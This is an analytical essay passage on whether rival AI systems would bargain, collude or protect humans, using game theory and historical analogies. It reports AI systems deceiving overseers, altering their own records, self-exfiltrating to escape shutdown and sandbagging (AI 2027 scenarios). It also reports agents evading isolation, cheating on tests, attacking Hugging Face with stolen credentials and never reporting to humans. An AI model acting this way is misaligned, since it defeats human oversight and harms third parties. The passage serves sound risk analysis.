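Fearon identified three obstacles that can lead to war anyway. One is private information. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, A will insist on 70 and B on 50, which adds up to more than the prize of 100. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a secret weapon may stop working once the other side knows about it. AI systems would have many such secrets, because their abilities can change from month to month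 with few outward signs.

A deal may also fail because one side cannot commit to keeping it. A and B might agree today to split the prize equally, but both know that A will soon be strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time. A could then demand between 70 and 90, leaving B with 30 at most. B can get 40 by fighting now, so it fights, though both sides would prefer a lasting equal split. This problem could be severe among AI systems that improve quickly.

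Finally, some prizes can't be divided. Two systems might each want sole control of a single powerful successor, for example. Fearon thought this was rarely a serious obstacle, because the sides can usually compensate each other or take turns. They could also toss a coin for the whole prize, which would give each an expected value of 50. But the loser would have to accept the result, so the two sides would again need a way to commit to their agreement.

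None of these obstacles protects people directly. If A and B fail to agree, they may fight a war that kills bystanders. People are better off only if one of the systems seeks an agreement with them instead.

### What people could offer one side

People would have to offer an AI system more than it could expect from joining the other one. Suppose people still hold the prize of 100, and a joint attempt by A and B to seize it has an 80 per cent chance of success. If A and B would split the prize equally, the attempt has an expected value of 40 to A. People could offer A a guaranteed 41 to expose B and keep 59 for themselves.

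B would make a counteroffer. It could promise A 80 of the 100, which would be worth 64 to A after allowing for the risk of failure. People would then have to offer at least 65. If B would rather see A win than people, it could promise A everything, which would be worth 80 to A. In theory people can always outbid B, because they already hold the 100 and B can offer only a chance at it, but they could have to give up four-fifths of what they were trying to protect.

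A also has to believe that people will reward it. Once B is gone, they could switch A off or retrain it, and A knows that developers try to correct misaligned systems. People, in turn, have to worry that A, with no rival left, could collect its reward and then take the rest of the prize. Legal promises to AI systems would reassure A only if it expected courts to enforce them, and they would do nothing to reassure people.

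The bids in this example are also much larger than any reward people have in mind for a helpful system. The forum post compares such rewards to offering an AI two extra paperclips while it negotiates with its peers over a galaxy. This comparison assumes that the system always wants more. A system that had modest aims or disliked risk might well take a small, certain reward.

### A worked case in two scenarios

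*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In one ending, both companies develop misaligned systems, which train their successors to be loyal to themselves instead of to their governments. The successors, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, then design a third system together, Consensus-1, to divide the world's resources between the two sides. Neither side trusts the other, but each can trust Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement because both helped to build it.

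In the summer of 2027 DeepCent is the weaker party, with 10 per cent of the world's computing power to OpenBrain's 20, and it is two months behind. It still gets a reasonable share, because Agent-5 knows that excessive demands could lead DeepCent-2 to destroy them both. Bargaining theory helps to explain why a system that can't win may still get a good deal if it can do enough damage. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over something worth 100. If A would lose 10 in the fighting, war is worth 70 to it, and it should hold out for at least that much. If it would lose 60, war is worth only 20, and it should accept any share above that.

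Gatlen, who published a response to the scenario, finds the deal implausible because he thinks the two systems are too unequal and would have too much difficulty negotiating. In theory, inequality alone isn't an obstacle, at least while the weaker side can do serious damage in a war. The difficulty of negotiating is a better objection, since both systems have secrets and their relative strength is changing quickly.

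Gatlen also suggests that an advanced AI might be afraid to build its own successor. Agent-4 could not be sure that its successor, Agent-5, would share its aims, any more than OpenBrain could be sure of Agent-4. It might even do poor work on purpose to avoid being replaced. The objection also applies to the joint successor, Consensus-1, which has to be loyal to two parties. If the systems can't solve alignment, they can't safely create the system that is supposed to enforce their treaty. Supporters of the alliance argument reply that superintelligences would probably solve it. They may be right, but until the systems do, they are less dangerous as a group, and people would have some time to act.

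A second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds two other American companies that are only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's system, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and it is wary of the stolen copy. The two nevertheless merge into a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can easily betray the other.

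Meanwhile a third system, Elara-3, opposes Agent-4. The American government orders the two to test each other and gives each access to the other's memory and records. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has ever done. Human experts can't be sure which to believe. The President eventually judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has an ally in China, and copies of Agent-4 are still running there. Before DeepCent freezes those copies too, Agent-4 secretly sends itself to computers around the world.

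The scenario ends with another joint system, also called Consensus-1. It limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and Deep-2, as the Chinese system is now called, to half, leaving the rest for people to distribute. The scenario's writers chose the outcome, so it is not evidence that any of this would happen, but it does show that rivalry and collusion can occur together. Agent-4 has an enemy and an ally at the same time, and one well-placed ally is enough to save it. Elara-3, the system that opposes Agent-4, looks increasingly trustworthy as testing goes on, so we can learn little from its conduct about what a misaligned rival would have done.

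### Whether AI systems could keep promises better than states

An AI system is a program, so another system might in principle be able to inspect it and work out what it will do. Governments can't prove to each other in this way that they will keep a treaty, because nobody can read their future intentions. The forum post calls such inspection plausible, though its main argument, about easier communication, doesn't depend on it. It predicts that superintelligences will be able to state their own values exactly, check each other's and build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of them all. People could not join this treaty, because they couldn't verify what they were signing or specify their own values in the same form.

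Nothing like this is possible with current models. Their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned parameters, and even their developers understand only parts of what those parameters do. A system would also need to confirm that the program it had inspected was the one running, and that no other copy with different instructions existed elsewhere.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that systems with different owners would be transparent to one another. A company has good reason to study its own AI closely, but no reason to let a competitor's AI do so. He also argues that most methods by which AI systems could learn to trust each other would help people oversee them. If two systems can determine each other's intentions by inspection, their owners can probably use the same technique. If they plan by sending messages, someone can read the messages, or pretend to be an AI and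 ask about the plan. A world in which AI systems can easily trust each other but people can't tell what they intend is therefore less likely than it seems when we consider the two problems separately.

This is a strong reply, but it may not always hold. A system much more capable than its overseers might understand inspection results that they could not. People could ask other AI systems to interpret the results, but they would then have to trust those systems. Owners may also lose control of who inspects what. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Deep-1 gets a complete copy of Agent-4 through theft, and government-ordered mutual testing gives the two American systems access to each other. Elara-3 finds its evidence through that testing, as Kulveit's argument would predict, but the same access could have helped less honest systems reach an agreement.

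If companies keep their own AI systems loyal, an uprising of AI systems against all owners becomes unlikely, but Kulveit does not conclude that people would then be safe. Companies and states would still compete through AI, and nobody knows how to align that competition with human interests either.

Some systems would have no opportunity to bargain. Another reader of the forum post described an AI service that receives a request, answers it and then forgets it. A system that assesses a patient's treatment and then a building's structure, with no memory in between, would struggle to negotiate over the future. This sensible design would make collusion much harder. But companies increasingly want agents that work for days on one task, and agents that should have been isolated do not always stay isolated.

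### What agents did when others misbehaved

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents combining. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate it. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

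OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered a way to leave messages for one another. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

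The agents generally knew that this was outside their task and often said so in their reasoning, but very few acted on it. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan after a fourth vetoed it as a form of social engineering. The fourth agent seems to have been the one that found the stolen credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack, so the limits it observed were not the ones its makers would have chosen.

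No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, so it should continue.

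Their reasons for helping each other are less clear. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The blogger Sean Goedecke reads the incident as self-interest. He cites an agent that reasoned that helping a peer would not advance its own task, but that the group might find a route that worked for everyone. He thinks these agents bargain and trade favours much as people do, and would fall into the same conflicts.

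Self-interest doesn't easily explain everything, however. Agents shared discoveries freely, and some ran experiments for the others that could have ruined their own chances of a good score. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results could save hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead, reluctantly. But many of the volunteers believed they had little left to lose, which makes their sacrifice look smaller. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt when it decided the danger to its score was too great.

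A reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence, where one of the investigators published a personal account, suggested a simpler explanation, which was that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communication and concealment helped them do so. If so, the agents needed no loyalty to AI as such, and future systems that combine against people might not need it either.

The agents also had trouble trusting one another. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had posted keys and together sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. This was quick progress on identifying who is speaking, but a signature can't show whether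 the signer will keep its word, which is the concern in Fearon's commitment problem.

All of this tests the third premise only weakly. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so their training gave them similar aims and habits. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Most importantly, the agents had no reason to compete, because one agent's good score did not lower another's, whereas misaligned systems competing for the world's data centres would gain at one another's expense.

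The incident is more informative about whether agents report misconduct. Mutual supervision depends on agents acting when they notice misconduct, but nearly all of these agents joined in. An obvious way to report problems, with a reward for using it, might have changed that, though nobody has shown this.

The investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI defined its scope and could remove confidential information. The researchers had six days on site and could not question the model behind most of the activity. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. The model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

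### Agents with opposing interests

Markets come closer to the case of AI systems with conflicting goals, because competing firms want each other's customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, which left the simulated customers worse off. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

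Repeated interaction makes this kind of collusion possible without trust. Suppose two firms each earn 60 a month at high prices and 40 in a price war. A firm that secretly undercuts its rival earns 70 for one month, and then the price war begins. Over ten months, each firm earns 600 if both cooperate, while a firm that cheats at the start earns 70 + 9 × 40 = 430. The firms can collude without liking each other or inspecting each other's code, as long as each expects cheating to reduce its future earnings.

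A takeover is different, because it may happen only once. The partner that makes the last move, after people have lost control, can take everything without fear of losing future cooperation. If both partners foresee this, each has a reason to betray the other earlier, and the alliance may never form. The war games described earlier fit this pattern, since every game with a known last round ended in war.

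AI systems may readily collude on prices, or to cover up each other's mistakes, and still distrust one another too much to attempt a takeover together. A coalition could reduce the danger of a final betrayal by taking power in small steps, so that its members could check at each step whether the others were keeping the bargain. People would also have more chances to notice a gradual takeover, provided that some AI system was willing to point it out.

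## What happens to third parties in a balance of power

Suppose the first three premises hold: several AI systems stay close in power, they don't all fail together, and whenever one tries to dominate, the others defeat it. The fourth premise is that this balance also protects people. But the members of a balance are the actors strong enough to resist one another. Anyone who is affected by the results but too weak to resist is a third party, like the households in the electricity example.

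Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines the danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. A prediction that no single system will win therefore doesn't settle how great the risk is.

A balance of power can stop any one party from dominating without protecting everyone. Suppose three powers have 100 units of strength each and share a neighbour that has 30. If one power takes all 30, it leads each of the others by 130 to 100, so they have good reason to stop it. If each takes 10, the neighbour is eliminated, but none of the three has cause to object because they are still equal, at 110 each.

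### How three powers divided Poland

States can preserve a balance of power by taking land from a third party, as they did in 1772. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared Russian control of the lower Danube. Frederick II of Prussia, who wanted the Polish land between two parts of his kingdom, promoted a settlement in which Russia would take land from Poland instead, and Austria and Prussia would take comparable shares. Balancing worked in that Austria's alarm helped keep Russia off the Danube, but Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

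Poland then did much of what a weak state is supposed to do. It signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 it adopted a new constitution that ended the right of a single member of parliament to block all legislation. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, and in January 1793 it agreed with Russia on a second partition and took a share. After a Polish uprising failed in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest, and Poland did not return as an independent state until 1918.

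Poland had an ally in Prussia, but Prussia stood to gain more from a deal with Poland's enemy than from keeping its promise. This is discouraging for the suggestion in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) that, in a multipolar world, people might ally with some AI systems against others, making it risky for any system to seize power by force.

Hundreds of small German territories survived the first partition of Poland, partly because Austria and Prussia were rivals. But after larger German states lost land to France, the Holy Roman Empire abolished more than a hundred of the small territories in 1803, largely to compensate the larger states.

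### Rules for dividing a continent

In 1870 European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa, and by 1914 they controlled about nine-tenths. They had few serious clashes among themselves because they had agreed on how to claim territory. Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, with no African ruler taking part. They agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there, but they drew few borders at the meeting.

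Later treaties fixed most of the boundaries, and some traded African land for concessions elsewhere. In 1890, Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar and gave up other claims in East Africa. In return it received, among other things, Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea. Britain and France came close to war in 1898, when their expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. They settled the dispute the next year by dividing the region between them.

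The Congo shows that a balance can even protect an abuser. King Leopold II of Belgium claimed the territory personally, and none of the larger powers wanted a rival to have it. In 1884 he promised France the first right to buy the Congo if he ever gave it up, which gave Britain and Germany a reason to want him to keep it. He held it until 1908. His agents forced the inhabitants to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death. Estimates of the deaths run into the millions, though nobody counted at the time.

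Ethiopia was the main exception. Its emperor, Menelik II, played the Europeans against one another and acquired modern rifles from several of them, including Italy. When Italy invaded, his army of roughly 100,000 defeated it at Adwa in March 1896. Rivalry among stronger powers helped Ethiopia a great deal because it gave the soldiers Ethiopia already had access to modern weapons.

### The Incas and their divided conquerors

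The conquerors of the Inca empire didn't cooperate. Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in November 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and many of the peoples they ruled joined the Spaniards. By the time Pizarro took the capital, Cusco, in November 1533, he probably had tens of thousands of local allies.

The Spaniards were soon fighting one another. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cusco from May 1536 until early 1537. Pizarro's former partner Diego de Almagro then arrived and seized the city from Pizarro's brothers. The brothers defeated and executed Almagro in 1538. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the Crown's army defeated them the following year. Manco sheltered some of the fugitives in his mountain refuge, and they killed him a few years later, apparently hoping to earn a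 pardon.

Rivalry among the strong does not reliably protect the weak. The Spanish civil wars helped Manco's small state hold out in the mountains, where it lasted until 1572, but the Incas did not recover during these years. Although the Spanish factions fought over which of them should rule Peru, they agreed that Spaniards should rule it.

One of the wars was about how to treat the conquered. The priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, whose account of the conquest Winter discusses in *Conquest*, described massacres by Pizarro in Peru and by others elsewhere. In 1542, partly under his influence, the Crown issued laws limiting the settlers' rights to Indian labour and tribute. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt against them, and his army killed the viceroy who had come to enforce them. The Crown defeated and executed Gonzalo in 1548, but by then it had withdrawn the rule the settlers hated most,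 which would have stopped them from passing these rights to their heirs. Although the conquered had a powerful advocate, they lost much of what he had won for them, because the settlers could fight the Crown, which also needed them.

### What protected the buffer states

Some weak states have long survived between strong ones. Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality in 1839. Britain cared most, because it didn't want another great power to hold the coast opposite its own. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed matching treaties with both, promising to fight alongside either one if the other entered Belgium, and both stayed out.

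The arrangement was weaker than it looked. In 1866 a French diplomat drafted a treaty under which Prussia would help France acquire Belgium, and France would accept Prussian leadership of Germany. Prussia's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, kept the draft and had it published in 1870 to embarrass France. Belgium was therefore safe partly because Prussia chose to expose the offer instead of accepting it. Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 despite Britain's guarantee, and its troops killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians within a few months. Britain honoured the guarantee, and Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation.

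Switzerland had mountain passes that neither France nor Austria wanted the other to control, and the European powers recognised its permanent neutrality in 1815. It also gave its neighbours reasons not to invade. In the Second World War it called up more than 400,000 soldiers and prepared to destroy its Alpine rail tunnels, while carrying goods between Germany and Italy and selling to both. Neutrality alone had not protected it in 1798, when French troops occupied the country.

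Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its land east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the river basin at the centre of the country. The agreement didn't cover the outlying provinces, and Siam surrendered several of them between 1904 and 1909.

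A buffer is useful when dividing it would make the rivals less safe. Suppose a weak state is worth 30 to two rivals, who could take 15 each. If a shared border would harm each of them by 20, through extra soldiers and fear of surprise attack, partition would leave each 5 worse off. If the harm were only 5, each would gain 10. Central Siam was closer to the first case for Britain and France. Poland's neighbours already shared borders elsewhere, and evidently thought Poland's land was worth having more of them.

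People would have this protection if AI systems preferred to leave something in human hands rather than risk a rival getting it. A chip factory that all of them need might be an example, since whoever controlled it could cut off the others' supply. Each system might then accept human ownership as its second choice after owning the factory itself. But the systems would only need the factory to stay neutral, and they might find a better custodian than humans, such as a new system that several of them had designed together. Most human property also wouldn't serve as a buffer between AI systems, because resources such as electricity and computing time are far easier to divide than a mountain pass.

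### When the members fight

Even when a balance of power works smoothly, it harms third parties by dividing them. It also depends on a willingness to fight, and wars kill people who have no part in the quarrel. During the First World War, Britain and Germany fought across East Africa, where roads were few and disease killed pack animals, so they used people to carry supplies. Roughly 100,000 African carriers in British service died, mostly of disease, in a war between two empires that had taken their land.

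Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AI systems to one, but they concede that if conflict between the systems were likely to persist, it might be safer to gamble once on one system being aligned. They don't estimate how likely persistent conflict is.

In their example, each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, so people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving with a single system. Suppose that in a world of many systems, war has a 1 per cent chance of wiping people out each year. Their chance of surviving for *t* years is then 0.99^*t*, which stays above 10 per cent for about 229 years. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, it falls to 10 per cent in only 45 years. The advantage of having many systems would also end sooner if the single system were more likely to be aligned. With a 50 per cent chance of alignment and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would end after 69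 years.

These figures assume that the danger never declines. If the yearly risk started at 5 per cent but halved every ten years, people would have nearly an even chance of surviving indefinitely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore right to worry about *persistent* conflict. People might survive a violent decade, but a small yearly risk that never declines eventually adds up to more than almost any one-time risk.

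Wars between AI systems may be worse for bystanders than wars between states. A government that starts a war exposes its own population to it. An AI system with copies in many places could lose those in one city and restore them from another, so it might accept a war that people could not survive. AI systems would also have less reason to fear retaliation in kind. In the Second World War, the main European armies kept stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each expected the same in return. Gas and pathogens would not harm an AI system directly. If one system planned to release a pathogen to kill the staff who maintained a rival's hardware, the rival could deter it by threatening to do the same only if the attacker also needed human staff.

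However, AI systems need power stations and factories at least as much as people do. This would give them some reason to spare the places where people live and work, though it would protect the machinery better than the people.

### When the members have other plans

People could also lose out without any division or war if AI systems used land, energy and materials for their own ends without regard for who else needed them. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems *dominate* people if they hold illegitimate power over what people do. They *incapacitate* people if they take away their ability to build a good life, for example by making food or shelter hard to get. They *disenfranchise* humanity if they replace humans in deciding how civilisation develops, which they could do completely even while people remained well fed.

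Dominating people takes effort, so an AI system would do it only for a reason, such as needing their labour or preventing their interference. Bales argues that these reasons apply mainly to systems of middling ability, because weaker ones can't control people and much stronger ones may gain little from human labour and face little threat from human interference. This argument covers only domination, not other kinds of harm. Bales adds that far more capable systems might change the world dramatically, and that they would lose one reason not to harm people if people provided nothing of value.

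He also thinks much depends on whether the systems' goals are broad or narrow. A system whose only goal is to give good stock tips today has no use for most of the planet, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, can use all of it. A balance of power may blur this difference. Even a system with narrow goals has to keep up with rivals that could attack it, so it has reason to collect energy and computing power that it would otherwise leave alone. The more evenly matched the systems are, the riskier it is for any of them to stop collecting more.

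Everything so far assumes that the AI systems hardly care about people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Carlsmith's argument needs more support for this assumption. Carlsmith has to show both that power would help AI systems reach their goals and that they would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to get it.

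The objection has some force, because keeping people alive might take few resources. Suppose five systems have 20 units of electricity each and people need 5 to live decently. One system that cared slightly about people could supply all 5, and having more systems makes it more likely that at least one cares. But that system would then have 15 units while each rival had 20. If 15 is enough to defend itself, it can save everybody. If not, then unlike a single dominant system, it has to choose between people's safety and its own, and slight concern for people probably won't be enough.

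### Whether AI systems would respect human property for their own sake

The best reply to all this doesn't require AI systems to care about people. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that they would leave human property alone because they need secure property themselves. Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, also wants the law to let AI systems own things. His prediction about how they would behave can be judged separately from that proposal, and it runs roughly as follows:

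1. Many AI systems with different abilities trade with one another, and none can manage alone.
2. They depend on property being secure, because no one works or invests much for what others may seize.
3. If some of them took everything people own, the rest would fear that they might be next.
4. The resulting loss of trade and investment would cost more than human property is worth.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution, and would win any war. His main explanation is that everyone else would start to wonder who would be next. He also points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. He told the interviewer Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent. War had already wrecked much of the economy, so the policy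 didn't cause the whole fall, though it surely caused a good share of it.

The first premise fails if one system can do without the others. Assadi accepts this, and puts the chance of a sudden surge of self-improvement, which could produce such a system, at 5 to 10 per cent. The premise would also fail if AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. He doubts that they could, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party might hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer.

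The second premise is the strongest, because systems that specialise and trade would almost certainly want some rule about who owns what. That rule wouldn't necessarily cover people, though, and most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

Filan (2026) pointed out in *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, that the usual reasons for respecting property concern people who produce things. Seizing a farmer's grain, for example, leaves less grain next year. If people no longer produced anything, taking what they owned would not reduce output. Assadi replied that today's best AI system will one day become useless too and will want to live on what it has saved, so a rule that the useless may lose everything would threaten every system that expects to be surpassed.

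Filan then imagined top systems that would never become obsolete and did 60 per cent of all work. Assadi thought the weaker systems, which did the other 40 per cent, might go on strike or demand higher wages if they saw people lose everything. The top systems could respond by seizing the weaker ones' computers and running more copies of themselves. The conquerors of Alaska would not have that temptation. Assadi answered that computers are easy to destroy, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own before they were seized. That would deter an attack on the weaker systems, at least if they could carry out the threat in time. It would protect people only if the weaker systems would make the same threat on people's behalf.

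Whether weaker AI systems would object to a seizure of people's property depends on how they interpret it. Suppose a weaker system has property worth 20 and could get 2 as its share of what people own. It should object if the precedent raises its own chance of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If its share would be 10, it should object only if the increase is more than 50 points. So the argument that weaker systems would object is weakest early on, when people still own most of the world and the shares would be large. It gets stronger as people become poorer relative to AI systems, but that offers some reassurance about the distant future only if people still own something by then.

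Several systems might also misjudge the danger. Filan suggested that each system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property, and that one seizure would make others more likely. If 100 systems acted independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 39 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and hoped that the systems would police one another to protect the rules. He puts the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

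### Rules that protect only their members

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the third premise. It argues that if you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that he might rob you. In the same way, AI systems could respect each other's property and not ours without being inconsistent. The supplement adds that they might inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't have to guess from past behaviour who was likely to steal.

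Assadi answers comparisons with animals by pointing out that AI systems and people can talk, whereas we can't explain a trade to an ant. He adds that people of very unequal sophistication do business all the time, and that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the man could hardly understand how Amazon works. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either of them, as are Alaska and the other 49 states, so neither case is much evidence about AI systems with no authority above them.

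The treatment of the Cherokees is a better test, because it took place among people who cared intensely about property. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that a European power's discovery of American land gave that power title against all other European powers. The Indians who lived there kept a right to occupy the land, but could sell it only to the government. The rule prevented quarrels among the colonisers and left the original owners with much weaker rights than the newcomers.

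By the 1820s the Cherokees farmed much as their white neighbours did, and they had a written constitution and treaties with the United States. Georgia wanted their land. In 1829 it passed a law that barred Indians from testifying in most cases involving white people, so a Cherokee robbed by a settler often could not prove it in court. In 1832 the state divided Cherokee territory into lots and gave them to white Georgians by lottery, although the Cherokees had not agreed to leave. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither the state nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1838 soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees, and thousands died in the camps and on the journey west.

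Assadi calls this policy irrational because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which made the later wars more costly. He may well be right, but that cost came from the distrust of other outsiders. There is little sign that the lottery winners feared for their own titles, or that white Americans invested less because Georgia had robbed the Cherokees, since they knew they were not in the group being robbed. For AI systems, the question is whether the dividing line would separate them from people, which would leave them all secure, or separate the useful from the obsolete, which would leave few of them secure.

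Assadi uses the pastor Martin Niemöller's lines about those who stayed silent while the Nazis came for others to describe how AI systems would reason. The lines are a good warning, but in them Niemöller also admits his own silence. By Assadi's own account, he had no objection until the persecution reached members of his congregation. AI systems might reason further ahead than he did, and Assadi expects them to because they will know that better systems are coming. But people in the 1930s could also have known that a regime that robbed one group might turn on another.

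Assadi also replies that the worst cases involved groups that had never shared a legal system. His clearest example of profitable total expropriation is Tasmania, where British colonists shared no laws with the island's people and had vastly better technology. Conquerors elsewhere usually took less. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and Assadi told Filan that an adviser talked the Mongols out of turning northern China into pasture by pointing out how much its people could pay in taxes, an argument that worked because they were still producing something.

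If people and AI systems shared an economy, with shares in the same companies and claims on the same banks, it would be harder to rob people without frightening everyone else, but still possible. After the United States entered the First World War, it seized the American property of German firms, even though they had acquired it under the same laws as everybody else. In December 1918 it auctioned off Bayer's American business, including its rights to the name "aspirin". Investors from other countries kept buying American shares. The government could single out German owners because it could find out who owned what, and AI systems that kept the world's accounts could do that even more easily.

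## What bargaining power humans have, and how AI reduces it

The households in the electricity example had no bargaining power, but people today have much more. They staff the power stations, buy most of what companies sell, pay taxes and sometimes riot. If they kept enough of that power, they could be part of a balance among AI systems instead of third parties to it.

Leverage is the ability to make others worse off by withholding something they need or by using force. It depends on how badly others need the thing and how quickly they could replace it, so people can lose leverage without anyone taking anything from them. Early in 1974, during a dispute with coal miners, the British government put much of industry on a three-day week, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost. By the time the miners struck again in March 1984, the government had built up large stocks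 of coal. During the strike, power stations burned more oil and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers went back after a year without a deal.

### What others need from people

| Source of leverage | Who needs it now | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employers, including the state | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes on wages and spending | Governments | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
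| Military and police service | Governments | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Consumer demand | Companies that sell to households | Sales to governments, other companies and AI systems |
| Votes | Politicians who want office | Nothing directly, but officials could stop acting on the results |
| Ownership | Companies that want capital or land | The savings of automated companies, or seizure |
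| Control of chips and power | Every AI system | Automated factories and power stations |

Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers have leverage because they can stop supplying something. The leverage of voters and owners depends much more on what other people do. Shareholders have some control over a company only because managers, courts and police uphold their rights, and an election removes a president only if the civil service and the army accept the result.

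Control of hardware is probably the strongest of these sources against AI systems themselves. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and both need thousands of human specialists. But a threat to cut off the power is credible only if people can bear the consequences. Hendrycks expects some AI agents to entangle themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which would make switching them off very damaging. The leverage could even reverse, since *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how the leading AI companies might one day deny a country access to their systems, with an effect equivalent to a national strike.

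### What a strike costs as machines take over the work

Suppose a company produces 100 units of output a day, and 60 per cent of the work needs people. If they all go on strike, the machines keep doing the rest, and the company replaces the strikers, with other workers or new machines, at a rate of one unit of work a day. It loses 60 units on the first day, 59 on the second and so on, or 1,830 in all, which is about 18 days' normal output. If only 5 per cent of the work needs people, the company loses 5 units on the first day and 15 in all. The human share of the work is a twelfth as large, but the company loses less than a hundredth as much output, because it loses less each day and finishes replacing the strikers sooner.

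This assumes that the machines can manage without the strikers. If nothing works until the company has replaced every one of them, the strike costs far more:

| Share of work that needs people | Total loss if the machines carry on | Total loss if everything stops |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,830 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 465 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 15 | 500 |

A few workers whose jobs everything else depends on would still have considerable leverage, and could probably demand very high wages. That would do little for the people whom machines had already replaced, and it would give their employers a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

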